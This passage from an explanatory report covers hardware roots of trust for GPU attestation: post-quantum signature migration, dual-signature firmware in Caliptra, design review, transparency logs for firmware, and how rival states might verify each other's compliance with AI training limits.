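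Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. Garrett also notes that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out doesn't necessarily mean the NSA considers it insecure. Soghoian reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, but cautions that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people. They may call an algorithm broken if an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is impractical.

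If Valsorda is right and the attack becomes practical, an attacker could forge reports from Intel's processors without an interposer. The attack would not directly affect NVIDIA's or AMD's reports. But a customer with an NVIDIA GPU in an Intel server could no longer trust the evidence about its virtual machine, just as if someone had stolen the Intel processor's key. Customers who want to plan for this could ask providers for AMD servers in the meantime, although AMD's processors have also had serious attestation flaws.

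Buyers of new hardware have more reason to act now. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports an NSA warning that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could "require costly hardware replacement". It also reports that a US executive order from June sets a 2031 deadline for post-quantum signatures on the government's most important systems. A GPU bought today could easily still be in use then. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that some equipment may be impossible to secure later.

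Putting a new algorithm into ROM is also risky. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but a chip maker that had put HAWK in ROM could not have replaced it in chips already made.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA wants operators to be able to change algorithms. This is difficult in a root of trust, because an attacker might also be able to replace any code that the vendor can. Requiring two signatures from different algorithm families is safer. Caliptra 2.0 starts firmware only if it has both a valid ECDSA signature and a valid ML-DSA or LMS signature, so an attacker has to break both methods.

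### Opening the design to outsiders

Publishing a root of trust's design, as the Caliptra and OpenTitan projects do, lets many more people look for mistakes. An experienced reviewer might well have noticed AMD's use of an example key or the unchecked length in the Tegra X1. But the factory could still have built a chip that differs from the published design.

A laboratory can open some chips and compare their circuits with the design. If the factory altered 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one altered chip. The laboratory would still have to recognise the alteration. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that someone could weaken a chip's random-number generator by changing only the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which left the wiring looking normal under a microscope.

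Independent reviewers can also examine closed designs. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, runs a programme called S.A.F.E. in which approved companies review a vendor's firmware and publish a signed summary with the firmware's hash. A verifier could require that hash, so that a GPU passes only if its firmware has been reviewed. Reviewers can miss flaws, and every new release needs another review, which may delay urgent fixes.

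### Spreading trust over several parties

Using several verifiers protects a customer less if they all rely on the same reference values. If NVIDIA, Intel and an auditor all check a GPU's report against NVIDIA's reference values, one false reference file misleads all three. Their agreement is stronger evidence if the auditor has read the source code, built the firmware and obtained the hash independently. The auditor needs NVIDIA's cooperation to do this for NVIDIA's closed firmware.

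A buyer or regulator can rely less on the vendor's certificates by keeping its own list of GPU keys. When a shipment of 1,000 GPUs arrives, an inspector can have each one sign a nonce, then record its public identity key. The buyer or regulator then accepts only those 1,000 keys. A thief with NVIDIA's certificate-signing key could still certify a fake GPU, but its key would not be on the list. The list doesn't help if the factory kept copies of the GPUs' private keys.

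Caliptra can require the owner's signature on firmware as well as the vendor's, so neither the vendor nor someone who has stolen the vendor's key can install a new release without the owner's approval. This is useful to a foreign buyer who fears a hidden restriction in an update. It may suit an export regulator less, because the owner could also refuse a release that adds a location check.

A public log makes it harder for a vendor to give one customer special firmware in secret. It could work like this:

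1. The vendor adds the hash of every firmware release to a log to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody can delete them unnoticed.
2. The log's operator combines all the entries into one hash and signs it.
3. Independent observers compare the signed hashes they receive, to confirm that the operator shows everyone the same log.
4. A verifier accepts a GPU only if its firmware is in the log.

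The log can arrange its hashes in a tree, so a verifier doesn't have to download the whole log. Proving that a log of about a million entries contains a particular release takes only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Apple uses a similar log for Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests from iPhones and other devices. The devices send data only to servers whose software is in the log.

If NVIDIA were forced to sign malicious firmware for one provider, it would have to publish the firmware's hash in the log, and researchers could ask what the unfamiliar release was for. The log would not protect against a flaw or backdoor in the release that everyone receives. It could, however, help auditors check old reports after attackers learn to forge their signatures. If an auditor in 2032 examined such a GPU report dated 2026, the signature alone would not show that it was genuine, but a log entry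 from 2026 would show that the report existed before forgery became possible.

### Could rival states accept one side's root of trust?

A state can reasonably rely on a root of trust made by its own companies to check chips that it exports, as the US government would under the Chip Security Act. The government has to worry about foreign owners extracting keys, but NVIDIA is under US jurisdiction.

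Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the training of AI models and to inspect each other's data centres, and both use NVIDIA GPUs. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would receive reports backed by NVIDIA's certificates. The US government could secretly order NVIDIA to certify GPUs that don't exist or to approve firmware that miscounts operations, so China would have little reason to accept those reports without other evidence. In its own data centres, China would also worry that the reporting firmware contained a kill switch or sent secrets abroad. The United States would have the same problems with chips made in China.

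Nuclear arms control has long had a similar problem. Inspectors need to know that a measuring device gives true readings, and the inspected country needs to know that it doesn't reveal secrets. One solution is to choose the devices at random. If one side supplies 20 supposedly identical devices, the other can take apart 10 chosen at random and install the rest. If five of the 20 have been altered, the chance that none of the five is examined is about 1.6%.

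This works only if the examiners can understand the device. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University based their prototype device for inspecting nuclear warheads on the 6502, a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors. Caliptra's core has more than a thousand times as many. Specialists can examine the whole 6502, and someone who made one decades ago could hardly have planned to deceive a future warhead inspection. A 6502 couldn't keep up with the data entering and leaving a GPU, but it could record something that changes slowly, such as a rack's power use.

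For faster measurements, each state could supply its own security chip, and a report would count only if both chips signed it. To forge a report, a state would then have to defeat the other's chip as well as its own. Both chips would need to observe the GPU directly, because a second chip that only signed the first chip's figures would add no assurance. Each state would also have to let the other's chip into its data centres, so both would want to restrict what the chips can send out. No such pair exists for AI accelerators today, so for now rival states would have to rely mainly on evidence that neither side's vendor controls, such as on-site inspections and measurements of power use.
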